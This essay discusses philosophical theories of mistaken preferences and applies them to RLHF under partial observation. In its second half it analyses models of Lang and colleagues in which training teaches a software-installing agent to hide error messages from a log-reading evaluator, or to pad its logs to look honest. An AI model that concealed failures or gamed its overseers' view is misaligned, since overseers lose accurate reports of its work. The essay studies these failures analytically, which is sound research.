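All these theories require a fact about what the informed person would want. Sobel and Connie Rosati separately challenged this in the mid-1990s. In Sobel's example, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have had would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. After the first, the adviser is no longer such a person. To avoid this, the adviser could forget each kiss before the next, but would then have to remember them all at once to compare them, and nobody knows what that would do to a mind. Rosati argued that what we can appreciate depends on our personality, so an adviser able to appreciate every possible life might have changed too much to speak for us.

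Railton anticipated part of this problem. He compared it to a problem of measurement, because giving people the information needed to find out their interests may change those interests. In a footnote, he also suggested how to do without an adviser nobody can produce. We often know how a small correction to a person's beliefs would change their desires. For example, Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what the milk would do. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so we might extrapolate from small corrections to full information if their order makes no difference to the resulting desires. Railton called this condition "a big 'if'". A rater who is moved by an answer and then learns of its errors may well forgive more than one who learns of the errors first.

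Joe Carlsmith makes a more general complaint in *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. This view had been his best guess about ethics, but he worries that it is circular and indeterminate, and that it makes people passive about their own values. If different ways of becoming better informed would lead you to want different things, the theory doesn't determine which idealised self you should follow. Carlsmith concludes that, unless some strong empirical assumptions hold, no idealised self can be the final authority on what matters. You may have to decide for yourself how much to trust each one.

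These objections are stronger against theories of a good life than against a standard for ratings. The rater who approved the answer about open-access journals needed only the passage and enough time to check the quotations, not the ability to imagine every possible life. But users also ask chatbots whether to have children or give up a religion, and the objections apply fully to those answers. Someone who has become a parent knows far better what parenthood is like, but also wants different things partly as a result. It isn't clear that their later verdict should overrule their earlier one.

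### Why better information should count

Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a different question about the same theories. If our desires make things good for us, why rely on the desires we would have if informed, and not on the ones we have? Enoch compares informing people's desires to maintaining a watch. We charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time that the watch might get wrong. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, we would have no such reason. Enoch argues that improving a person's desires likewise makes sense if there is an independent truth about what is good, but then desires only track that truth and don't create it. Someone who rejects such truths has a natural reason to stay with actual desires, but those plainly give the wrong answers. Switching to informed desires only because they give better answers would be ad hoc.

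Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. A careful organiser has people clear their palates between flavours and changes the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample. The organiser can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win. The precautions are meant to give the tasters an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes, which is an independent fact, but the tasters' preferences still settle which is best. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is in a sense not a desire for the real thing.

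The white lines in the robot experiment helped people see whether the hand was holding anything, just as clearing the palate helps people taste accurately. OpenAI needed no theory about the objective value of grasping to add them. Sobel seems right about this kind of correction, but his argument gives less support to Brandt's treatment of the rater who dislikes sentences beginning with "and". She sees the sentences accurately, and she learns nothing more about what they are like to read from the facts about her schooling. For those facts to count, Brandt needs a further reason why a desire's history matters.

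Enoch also suspected that informed desires might be alien to the actual person. Sobel answers that a person would be very odd to refuse to ask locals about restaurants on the ground that the resulting desires would not be their own. This is convincing for restaurants, but less so for the adviser who has appreciated every possible life. Enoch allows that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value escapes most of his criticism, and Sobel points out that many defenders of informed desire had done so. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

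Railton's own position doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. He held that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest because of his condition, including his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus's advice results from those facts and does not create the interest. To that extent the adviser does resemble a well-maintained watch. But the facts count as Lonnie's interest only because of the wants they would produce in someone who understood them, so Railton has not introduced a value independent of everything Lonnie could care about.

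### Wanting the wrong thing with all the facts

Railton accepted that some people might be made so that repulsive things really were part of their good. He thought it better to call such things morally bad or ugly than to deny that they could be good for anyone. Objectivists think this view misses a kind of error, because a person who knows all the facts can still want something that is not worth wanting.

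Derek Parfit's simplest case is someone who knows that an event next year will put them in agony but, after considering it clearly and with full information, has no desire to avoid it. If all reasons come from desires, and no other desire of theirs is at stake, they have no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thought this incredible. He held that agony gives us a reason to avoid it because of what it is like, and that someone who doesn't respond to that reason is missing something, though not the kind of fact Lonnie was missing.

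In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that Tuesdays are otherwise like other days. His choice doesn't rest on a false belief, so it isn't an error by Hume's standard. It isn't an error by the informed-desire standard either, because he already has the relevant information.

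Sharon Street gave a Humean answer in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Richard Yetter Chappell sets out her argument and tries to rebut it in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Street first considers a man whose preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. His preferences conflict almost as if someone new took over his body once a week, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with any one of them. She then imagines a consistent man, Indy, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while it is happening. Rather like a monk who stays calm on hot coals, Indy has the pain but does not suffer from it in the usual way. Street argues that when we picture him in detail, he no longer seems so irrational.

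Chappell objects that Street has changed the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it was Tuesday. So his choices may reflect a difference in how pain feels, while Parfit's man cares about the day itself. To separate the two, Chappell proposes that Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, while brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

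The working test gives an implausible result here. While the man suffers on Tuesday, he wants the agony to end, but only because he falsely believes that it is Wednesday. He would stop minding if he knew the truth, so the test counts his wish as a mistake. A Humean can consistently accept this and say that such a man would be so unlike us that our reactions to him are worth little, but that is a lot to accept.

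Warren Quinn made a different objection to the Humean picture in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993). He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds turned off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and has nothing against silence. If a desire is just a state that disposes a person to bring something about, he has a desire to turn on radios. Quinn thought this desire gave him no reason to do so, because a disposition to act justifies nothing unless the person also thinks the result would be good in some way.

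A rater might resemble the radio man by reliably clicking on the longer answer without enjoying long answers, thinking them better or believing that the instructions ask for them. These clicks would train a reward model as effectively as clicks that came from considered judgement. A Humean can reply that Quinn's man has only a tic, whereas real desires usually come with more, such as pleasure in getting the thing and attention to ways of getting it. If the radio man had these too, he would have a strange hobby and some reason to pursue it. This reply seems good enough for both the man and the rater, but it means that a Humean can't define desire purely by what people are disposed to do, the way the simplest direction-of-fit theories suggested.

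Street also criticizes objectivism. People could have consistent values utterly unlike ours, and she imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torture and others who care above all about counting blades of grass. If there is a truth about value that is independent of what anyone cares about, she argues, we would need extraordinary luck for our values to match it. Objectivists answer that this treats every coherent set of values as about equally likely to be the true one, and they see no reason to grant that counting grass was as likely at the outset to be valuable as avoiding agony.

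The argument about agony is hard to reject, but it helps less with ratings than it seems to. Agony is about as plainly bad as anything in ethics, and hardly anyone disagrees. Ratings more often depend on how frank a reply should be or whether a joke goes too far. To overrule a fully informed rater on such a point, a developer would need to know what is objectively better, and the evidence would mostly be other people's judgement.

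### Standards that belong to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating preferences as basic. The paper notes that a preference for one answer over another might be a disposition to choose it, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Each of these ranks two options without giving the reason. People usually work out their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as *helpful*, *honest* or *novel* that both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an answer was helpful, for example, a rater has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the answer brought them closer to doing it.

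Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of the values that matter, then weighs those values against one another as far as possible, and only then decides. The second stage can fail, for example when someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. If a developer insists on a comparison, the reward model will learn a preference that the person never had. Approval, informed desire and objective value all tend to assume that there is a correct verdict.

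Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of being aligned with preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Systems would still learn from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Because the standards would differ between systems, no single system would have to satisfy the sum of everyone's preferences.

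The proposal changes what makes a rating wrong. Hume could not fault the rater who knowingly preferred a charming wrong answer to a dull right one. But if the question was whether a good assistant would have given that answer, the rater got it wrong, however much they enjoyed reading it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods treat a judgement made under a particular norm as the rater's overall preference. This is a good reason to ask raters more precise questions.

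It is less clear that a role can replace the other standards. People have assistants because they want things done, and a Humean will say that a good assistant is just one that serves those wants well. Agreement can also rest on false beliefs. If everyone concerned agreed that a medical assistant should recommend a treatment that doesn't work, they would all be making an instrumental error, and the role would give them no way to see it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also rely on informed desire when they discuss how to learn from people's flawed decisions. They favour models that link preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". Their proposals, offered as a research agenda, are persuasive about what to ask raters, but they still seem to need one of the older standards to explain what makes a rater's answer correct.

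### A speech for a retirement party

Marta asks a chatbot for a speech to give at her colleague Paul's retirement party. It offers her a warm draft and a funny but cruel one that will humiliate Paul in front of his colleagues. Marta gives the cruel draft a thumbs-up. She began to hate Paul eleven years ago, when she believed he had blocked her promotion. She has since learned that he argued for it, but she still hates him and wants him humiliated for its own sake. She understands both drafts and correctly predicts how the cruel one will affect Paul, but she hasn't considered how giving the speech will affect her.

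If approval is the standard, Marta's rating is not mistaken, because she preferred the cruel draft. It is not mistaken on Hume's standard either, but only because it does not depend on a false belief. A few years earlier, when she still believed the story about the promotion, the same rating would have been mistaken if learning the truth then would have ended her grudge.

Under informed desire, whether Marta's choice is a mistake depends on facts about her that aren't evident from her rating. Brandt would ask whether her hatred would survive if she kept vividly in mind that Paul had taken her side. If it would fade, she is making a mistake now, although she believes nothing false. Railton would consult Marta-Plus, who might dislike Paul as much as ever but see that the speech will lose Marta her friends at work, and so want her to pick the warm draft. But Marta-Plus might know all this and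 still want Paul humiliated, even if Marta loses those friends. Marta's choice would then be correct under informed desire. An objectivist would still say that she chose the wrong draft, because Paul has done nothing to deserve humiliation and Marta's desire for it doesn't make it worthwhile.

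## Partial observation: whether the evaluator or the learning system is mistaken

Marta could read both drafts in full, so the dispute was only about what she wanted. People who rate an AI agent's work on a computer often see much less, perhaps a log file or a short summary. Lang and colleagues modelled this situation and left the rest of standard RLHF theory unchanged.

### How good a run is and how good it looks

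The evaluator still cares about the return $G$ of the whole run, but she sees only an observation of it, such as a log, and different runs can leave identical logs. From the log $o$ she forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each run $s$ that might lie behind it. She then values the log at the return she expects:

$$V(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

If she thinks a log is equally likely to have come from a run worth 10 or a run worth 0, she values it at 5. When she compares two logs, she follows the sigmoid rule, using these expected returns instead of the actual ones.

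Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats her choice between two logs as a choice between two complete runs, so the reward model learns to score each run by the value of its log. Lang and colleagues call this score $G_{\text{obs}}$. They show that with unlimited comparisons the reward model would learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, so training maximises how good the runs look. The evaluator would want the policy with the highest average $G$, written $J$.

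This model is Humean in form, although its inventors don't describe it that way. $G$ is given, and nothing in the model could make it wrong. $B$ can be any set of probabilities, however unreasonable. Apart from random slips, then, the evaluator can go wrong only through what she believes. $G$ also applies to runs, not logs, so she likes a clean log only because of what she thinks it shows about the run, just as the man in Williams's example wanted what was in the bottle only because he thought it was gin.

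The model simplifies real evaluators. It assumes that they calculate an expected value, and it leaves out the tired rater who knows the right answer but clicks on the other one. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model. Lang and Forré later dropped the assumption that people assign probabilities to whole runs. In their version, an evaluator has beliefs about features of a run, such as whether a proof is correct, and the return is the sum of those features weighted by how much she likes each one. This version is more realistic, and it still treats her beliefs, but not her desires, as things that can be wrong.

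### An agent that hides its error messages

The main example in the 2024 paper is an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which always works. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's package for running computations on the card, but this attempt can fail. The agent can also add an instruction to its command to discard any error message, and the evaluator reads only the log.

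| What happened | What the log shows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both installed | Two success messages | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − r |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |

The number $r$ is how much more the evaluator minds a hidden failure than a logged one. The last two runs leave the same log, which shows nothing after the drivers. Her suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees that log.

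Suppose $r = 1$, the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5, and CUDA has a 0.5 chance of installing. A silent log comes from a run worth either 1 or −5, so she values it at −2. An agent that always tries to install CUDA and logs its errors gets 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails, which averages 3.5. The evaluator's estimate is also 3.5, because nothing is hidden. An agent that hides its errors gets 11 or −5, which averages 3. But she values its failures at −2, so she estimates its average at 4.5, and RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors.

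The two policies differ only when the installation fails. Hiding then leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at $1 - 6q$, where $q$ is the probability she gives to a silent log concealing a failure. Honesty leaves an error message, which she values at −4. Hiding looks better to her whenever $1 - 6q > -4$, or $q < 5/6$, so she prefers it even if she thinks that four in five silent logs conceal a failure.

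Lang and colleagues checked this by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion the theory predicted. Because the simulated evaluator followed the theory's assumptions, this result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

### Looking better than the best policy

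In the model, a run's overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate, $G_{\text{obs}}$, exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ falls short of $G$, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's errors, $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$, are the averages of these over its runs. In the example, each hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2, an overestimate of 3. This happens in half of the hiding policy's runs, so its average overestimation error is 1.5.

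Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates it more (higher $\bar E^+$) and scores it higher (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). It shows overjustification if she underestimates it less (lower $\bar E^-$) but it is worth less (lower $J$). The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour reporting, the advisor knows more about that work but has no time to help with what comes next.

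Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, used his childhood chores as an illustration in Filan's interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). A child who would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which disturbs them while they watch television and makes the cleaning take longer.

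Theorem 4.5 of the paper says that when RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't among those that look best, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation or overjustification, or both. The proof is short. For any single run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

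$$\bar E^+ - \bar E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

Replacing the truly best policy with the one RLHF picks raises $J_{\text{obs}}$, because RLHF picks the policy that looks best, and lowers $J$. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ therefore rises, and so does $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, which equals it. This means that $\bar E^+$ rose, $\bar E^-$ fell, or both. If $\bar E^+$ rose, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ also rose. If $\bar E^-$ fell, it shows overjustification, because $J$ also fell.

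*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation overestimates its value by more than it overestimates the best policy's, and the gap is at least as large as the difference in their true values. In the example, hiding errors has a true value 0.5 lower than the best policy's, but its overestimate is 1.5 larger.

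The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, however uninformative. Suppose instead that the same run leaves a log valued at 4 half the time and a log valued at 0 the other half, and the evaluator compares the run with something worth 0. She picks the run 98% of the time when she sees the first log and 50% when she sees the second, or about 74% overall. Inverting the sigmoid rule turns 74% into a value of about 1.05, but the average value of the logs is 2. So with random observations the reward model no longer learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, and nothing guarantees that RLHF maximises how good runs look. The accounting identity still holds, so any policy that looks better than the best one but is worse will show one of the two failures, however it was found.

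That generality is a strength, but it comes from a weak conclusion, which doesn't specify which failure will occur or how much value will be lost. The names of the failures also suggest more than their definitions require. Suppose there are four actions, worth 10, −100, 8 and 6. The evaluator can't tell the first from the second or the third from the fourth, and thinks each member of a pair equally likely. Either of the first two looks worth −45 to her and either of the last two looks worth 7, so RLHF will avoid the best action because she can't tell it from the worst. If the agent takes the action worth 8, she underestimates it by 1. This counts as overjustification because she would have underestimated the best action by 55, even though the agent has made no effort to justify anything.

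### When doing nothing is best

Overjustification appears in the installation example if CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is 0.1 and $r$ stays at 1, trying and logging errors is worth −2.5, trying and hiding them is worth −3.4, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the agent should stop. The table compares the three policies in the two situations, with a very suspicious evaluator in the second.

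| Policy | Success 0.5, suspicion 0.5: worth | Looks like | Success 0.1, suspicion 0.9: worth | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The suspicious evaluator values a silent log at −4.4, so an agent that sensibly stops appears to be hiding something. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will fail and to log the failure. This shows the evaluator that the agent is hiding nothing, but it reduces the actual reward by 3.5 per run.

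A more trusting evaluator would do no better. With no suspicion at all, she values a silent log at 1. Stopping then appears to be worth 1, but hiding appears to be worth 2 on average, because it leaves the same silent log nine times in ten and visibly succeeds the other time. At any level of suspicion, stopping earns the value she gives a silent log, while hiding earns either that value or the higher value of a success. RLHF will therefore never choose to stop, and her suspicion affects only whether the agent hides its pointless failures or logs them.

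In the paper's other example, an agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 to the return and a logged failure subtracts 1, but the normal installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can ask for detailed output, which would prove a success but produce a long log the evaluator doesn't want to read. Suppose the installation works half the time and the long log subtracts 1. The ordinary quiet installation is best, since it adds 2 on average. If the evaluator thinks a silent log probably means a successful installation, RLHF will teach the agent to skip NumPy and still get the credit. If she thinks the chance of that is below 30%, RLHF will teach the agent to print the long log. RLHF never teaches the agent to choose the quiet installation, however likely she thinks it is that a silent log means success.

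Filan suggested that overjustification may be a drawback of worrying about deception, and Emmons agreed that it can be seen that way. Filan also thought an agent that takes pains to keep people informed sounded rather good, especially for someone designing the next version. Emmons replied that overjustification is more a trade-off between two things we want than a new danger. That seems right when the drawback is a long log, but it is less reassuring when the agent has to break something to prove that it wasn't secretly doing damage.

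### Uncertain about the run, wrong about the policy

Suppose that, in the earlier example with a 0.5 chance of success, the evaluator reads logs from many different versions of the agent and knows that half of all silent logs conceal a failure. She compares a silent log, which she values at −2, with a log that shows an error, which she values at −4, and prefers the silent one. But this silent log did conceal a failure, so she has preferred a run worth −5 to a run worth −4.

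But she didn't believe the agent had stopped. She thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden failure, which was correct for logs like this one. On the Humean view, she was unlucky rather than mistaken, like the evaluator with the two proofs.

The reward model receives the evaluator's choice as a comparison of two complete runs, with the run containing a hidden failure ranked above the run containing a logged one. This misreports her values, since she minds hidden failures more. She was comparing only the logs, and given what she knew, she would be right to make the same choice again. The learning system makes the mistake when it treats her ranking of the logs as a ranking of the runs. Lang and colleagues call this model misspecification, meaning that the standard method has the wrong model of how the evaluator chose.

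The evaluator rates silent logs 3 too high when they conceal a failure and 3 too low when the agent simply stopped, so her errors cancel over the whole collection. But reinforcement learning changes which logs she sees. It moves towards policies whose runs she overrates and away from those whose runs she underrates, so her feedback becomes biased as training proceeds.

A reward model fitted by a formula probably has no beliefs, so calling the learning system mistaken is shorthand. If anyone has a false belief here, it is the developers. They make an instrumental error because they want an agent that installs software well and wrongly think that standard training on these ratings will produce one. Developers who know that their evaluators see only logs, and go ahead because anything better is too expensive, make no error. They are more like the user who picked the quick script knowing the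 odds.

An evaluator can also be plainly mistaken in this example. Suppose she is certain that silence means the agent stopped. She then values every silent log at 1 and makes a factual error whenever a failure was hidden. Hiding then appears to be worth 6. Her ratings still correctly reflect that she would rather the agent stopped than failed. Lang and Forré propose crediting feedback to what the evaluator believes happened. In the robot hand case, the praise would be credited to grasping the ball, which is what the evaluators wanted to praise. Her approval of the silent log would likewise be credited to stopping. If someone knew what she believed about the run, the system would then learn nothing false about her desires from her mistake.

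### Knowing the policy

An evaluator who knows exactly how the agent behaves could do much better. Lang and colleagues prove in an appendix that if she knows the policy and the environment, and reasons about them as an ideal Bayesian, then $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, meaning that on average the policy looks exactly as good as it is. This holds even if she observes nothing, because she can work out the policy's value from what she already knows.

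She can still be wrong about individual runs. Suppose an early version of the agent stops after installing the drivers in half its runs and tries to install CUDA with errors hidden in the other half. In 100 runs it produces 50 silent logs by stopping and 25 by hiding a failure. One silent log in three conceals a failure, but she values every silent log at −1. She undervalues 50 runs by 2 points each and overvalues 25 runs by 4 points each. Both errors total 100 points, so they cancel, and her overall value for the policy, 2 per run, is correct.

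Her belief is accurate for that policy but may not be for the next one. Suppose the developers train on her ratings while she goes on valuing silent logs at −1. By her ratings, hiding errors every time is worth 5, logging them is worth 3.5, and stopping is worth −1, so the agent learns to hide errors every time. Every silent log now conceals a failure. Her belief that one in three does was true when she formed it but is now false, and nothing in the logs shows this.

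The evaluator makes no error by being unsure what happened in one run, but "a third of these silent logs conceal a failure" is a factual claim about how the agent behaves. If she believes it of the trained agent, her belief is false. Correcting it would lower her rating of a silent log from −1 to −5, so by the working test her rating is mistaken. If she instead doesn't know how this agent behaves and is relying on the rate among agents she has met, she is uncertain about the policy as well as the run, but she believes nothing false. Her choices are the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on them would be the same too.

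Suppose she finds out and starts valuing silent logs at −5. She then rates hiding at 3 and logging at 3.5, so further training makes the agent honest. The silent logs disappear, so she gets no more evidence about what silence means. If a few months of honest logs lower her suspicion below 5/6, and the agent is still training and happens to try hiding an error, she will again rate hiding above logging. Filan described the general difficulty: if the evaluator gives deception an 80% chance, the agent will overjustify, and if she gives it 1%, the agent will deceive her. To be right, she has to hold a belief that produces an agent that behaves as she expects.

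Sometimes the evaluator can hold a belief that no run contradicts and still get a bad policy. Suppose CUDA has only a 0.1 chance of installing. If she puts the probability that a silent log hides a failure above 5/6, the agent attempts the installation and logs its failures. She then sees no silent logs, judges every log she does see correctly, and values the policy at its true worth of −2.5. A policy that stopped after installing the drivers would have been worth 1. Because her suspicion concerns a log that never arrives, no run can show that it was wrong. The agent therefore keeps breaking the installation even though the evaluator has made no factual error.

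Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had thought about an evaluator who chooses how to interpret observations based on how that choice will affect training, which they called "strategically choosing B". In the 0.5 case, an evaluator who thinks a silent log has an even chance of hiding a failure could rate every such log as if she were sure it hid one, and she would get an honest agent. These ratings misreport her estimate but serve her ends. If she instead rates sincerely because she thinks sincere ratings will train a good agent, she makes an instrumental error about the effects of her ratings, even though her estimate is sound.

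Sometimes no choice an evaluator makes between the things she sees, whether sincere or strategic, can make RLHF prefer the best action. Lang and colleagues give an example in which two outcomes look the same to her, and the better one is slightly harder to reach because an attempt at it sometimes ends in a third outcome that looks different. If her ratings favour the appearance the first two share, RLHF picks the worse of them, because that option produces the appearance every time. If her ratings favour the third outcome, RLHF picks that instead.

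In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a person's goals but must learn what they are. They prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs even while the assistant restricts what she sees. Calibrated means that what she calls 70% likely happens 70% of the time. If the policy keeps changing, she only needs to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes. Hiding information then makes her less certain without making her wrong, so they call this interference rather than deception. They also show that a perfectly aligned assistant may have good reasons to hide information. For example, someone who makes more mistakes when given all the details may choose better with fewer.

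This gives some reason to question the name "deceptive inflation". If the evaluator's suspicion always matched the policy she was rating, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ for every policy, and no policy could look better than the best one. So deceptive inflation always involves a mismatch between what she expects of the agent and what it does. But the mismatch doesn't always involve a false belief, as in the case of the evaluator who had no idea which agent she was rating. Lang and colleagues took their notion of deception from Park and colleagues, who require false beliefs, but they measured overestimation, which is slightly broader. Filan also worried that, by this definition, whether an agent deceives can depend on how badly the human reasons. In the example Filan and Emmons discussed, a robot opens a refrigerator door and its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the house. Emmons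 answered that the definition deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the agent and fits best when training selected the behaviour. Opening the door becomes a problem once it earns a thumbs-up and the robot learns to do it more.

### Other standards for the same log

The standard method misinterprets the evaluator's approval even if we treat that approval as final and say she can't be wrong to prefer the silent log. She approved of the log, but the method treats this as approval of the run. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that she cares about the log rather than the run. An agent that hid every error would then be serving her well, almost regardless of whether it installed the software.

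The informed-desire standard counts more ratings as defective than the Humean view does. If the evaluator had all the facts, she would value each run at its actual return, so any gap between $V$ and $G$ is a defect in the rating, even if it comes from well-founded uncertainty. As with the two proofs, this standard is more useful for deciding what to train on than for judging the evaluator.

If a rating should meet the standards of a role, such as an inspector's, then an evaluator who can't tell a cautious agent from a dishonest one ought to say so and ask to see more. The evaluator in the model can't do this because she must choose between any two logs she is given. Letting her decline to choose, as Christiano and colleagues let their contractors do, would keep doubtful verdicts out of the data, but the reward model would still score those runs.

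Only an objectivist can find fault with $G$ itself. Suppose the evaluator minds hidden failures no more than logged ones, so that $r$ is 0. If CUDA has an even chance of installing, hiding and logging are then both worth 3.5 to her. RLHF will choose to hide errors unless her suspicion amounts to certainty, but by her own desires she loses nothing. At a suspicion of 0.5, the hiding policy looks to her to be worth 4.75, so it still meets the definition of deceptive inflation, although it is as good as any policy she could have had. An objectivist can say that she ought to mind when an agent conceals its failures from her, whereas a Humean can only ask whether she has thought about what it will be like to look for a fault that the log doesn't show.

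## Whether the evaluator's desires can be recovered from mistaken feedback

To call a rating mistaken, a Humean has to separate what the evaluator wanted from what she believed. That was easy in the installation examples, which stipulated both. A developer usually has only the ratings, and each rating depends on both a belief and a desire.

### Working backwards from known beliefs

Lang and colleagues ask how much a developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could learn about $G$ from unlimited comparisons. They write her beliefs as a table $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each log and a column for each run. Multiplying the table by the list of returns gives the value she puts on each log. Her choices depend only on the differences between these values, so the developer can't use them to distinguish two sets of desires that give every log the same value.

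Theorem 5.2 makes this exact. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all her choices if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best, and $G'$ is a change to her desires that meets two conditions. It must lie in the kernel $\ker \mathbf{B}$, which means that it averages to zero under her beliefs whichever log she sees. It must also lie in the image $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, where $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the values of the states in a run to get its return, so one could produce the change just by revaluing individual states. The ambiguity is the set of changes that meet both conditions. If it contains only zero, her choices determine $G$ up to a constant.

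In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the instruction to discard error messages, because there was no error to discard. Both kinds of success are worth 11 to the evaluator. Suppose that when she sees a success, she thinks each kind is equally likely. She would also value the log at 11 if a success with the instruction were worth 21 to her and one without it were worth 1. A developer can therefore learn only the average from her choices. If CUDA has a 0.5 chance of installing, a developer who settled on 21 and 1 would calculate that hiding errors is worth 8 and logging them is worth −1.5, and would train the agent to hide its errors despite having modelled her beliefs perfectly. The evaluator has made no mistake about the successes either, since she is unsure which kind she is looking at and doesn't care.

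The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from an agent that skipped NumPy, because a run's value must be the sum of the values of its states. Her choices between other logs show that a failed NumPy installation lowers a run's value by 1 point, and she can recognise a run in which Python installed and NumPy then failed. A run that stopped after Python must be worth 1 point more than that. Once the developer knows what stopping is worth to her and how likely she thinks it is, the developer can work out the value of a quiet success from the value she puts on a silent log. This would not work if a failure bothered her more once Python was in place, because the amount it subtracted would then depend on the rest of the run.

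### Four simulated tests

Lang and colleagues tested this on two versions of each task with a simulated evaluator. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, then found the best policy for each.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's view of a silent log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
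| CUDA, 0.5 | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 90% likely to hide a failure | Tries, logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 90% likely to mean success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 10% likely to mean success | Prints the long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

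Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while belief-aware learning found it in three of the four cases. The theory predicts both NumPy results but does not settle the CUDA cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck.

The arithmetic suggests why the lucky result occurred there and not in the first row. When CUDA has an even chance of installing, hiding errors looks best once the reward model scores a success with errors suppressed more than 1 point above a plain success. When the chance is only 0.1, trying looks better than stopping only if the reward model scores a plain success above 46 or a success with errors suppressed above 55. The true value of each is 11, so a moderate error in either score does no harm. In each case, ten training runs all led to the same policy, which also suggests that more than chance was involved.

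These were very small problems, and the reward models were trained on the simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF, so modelling the evaluator's beliefs is not guaranteed to improve on standard RLHF while any ambiguity remains. Theorem 5.4 shows that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the developer's account of her beliefs causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred returns.

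### Beliefs about features

No developer could write down an evaluator's probability for every way a long computer session might have gone. Lang and Forré's version, which uses beliefs about features, requires the developer to specify much less.

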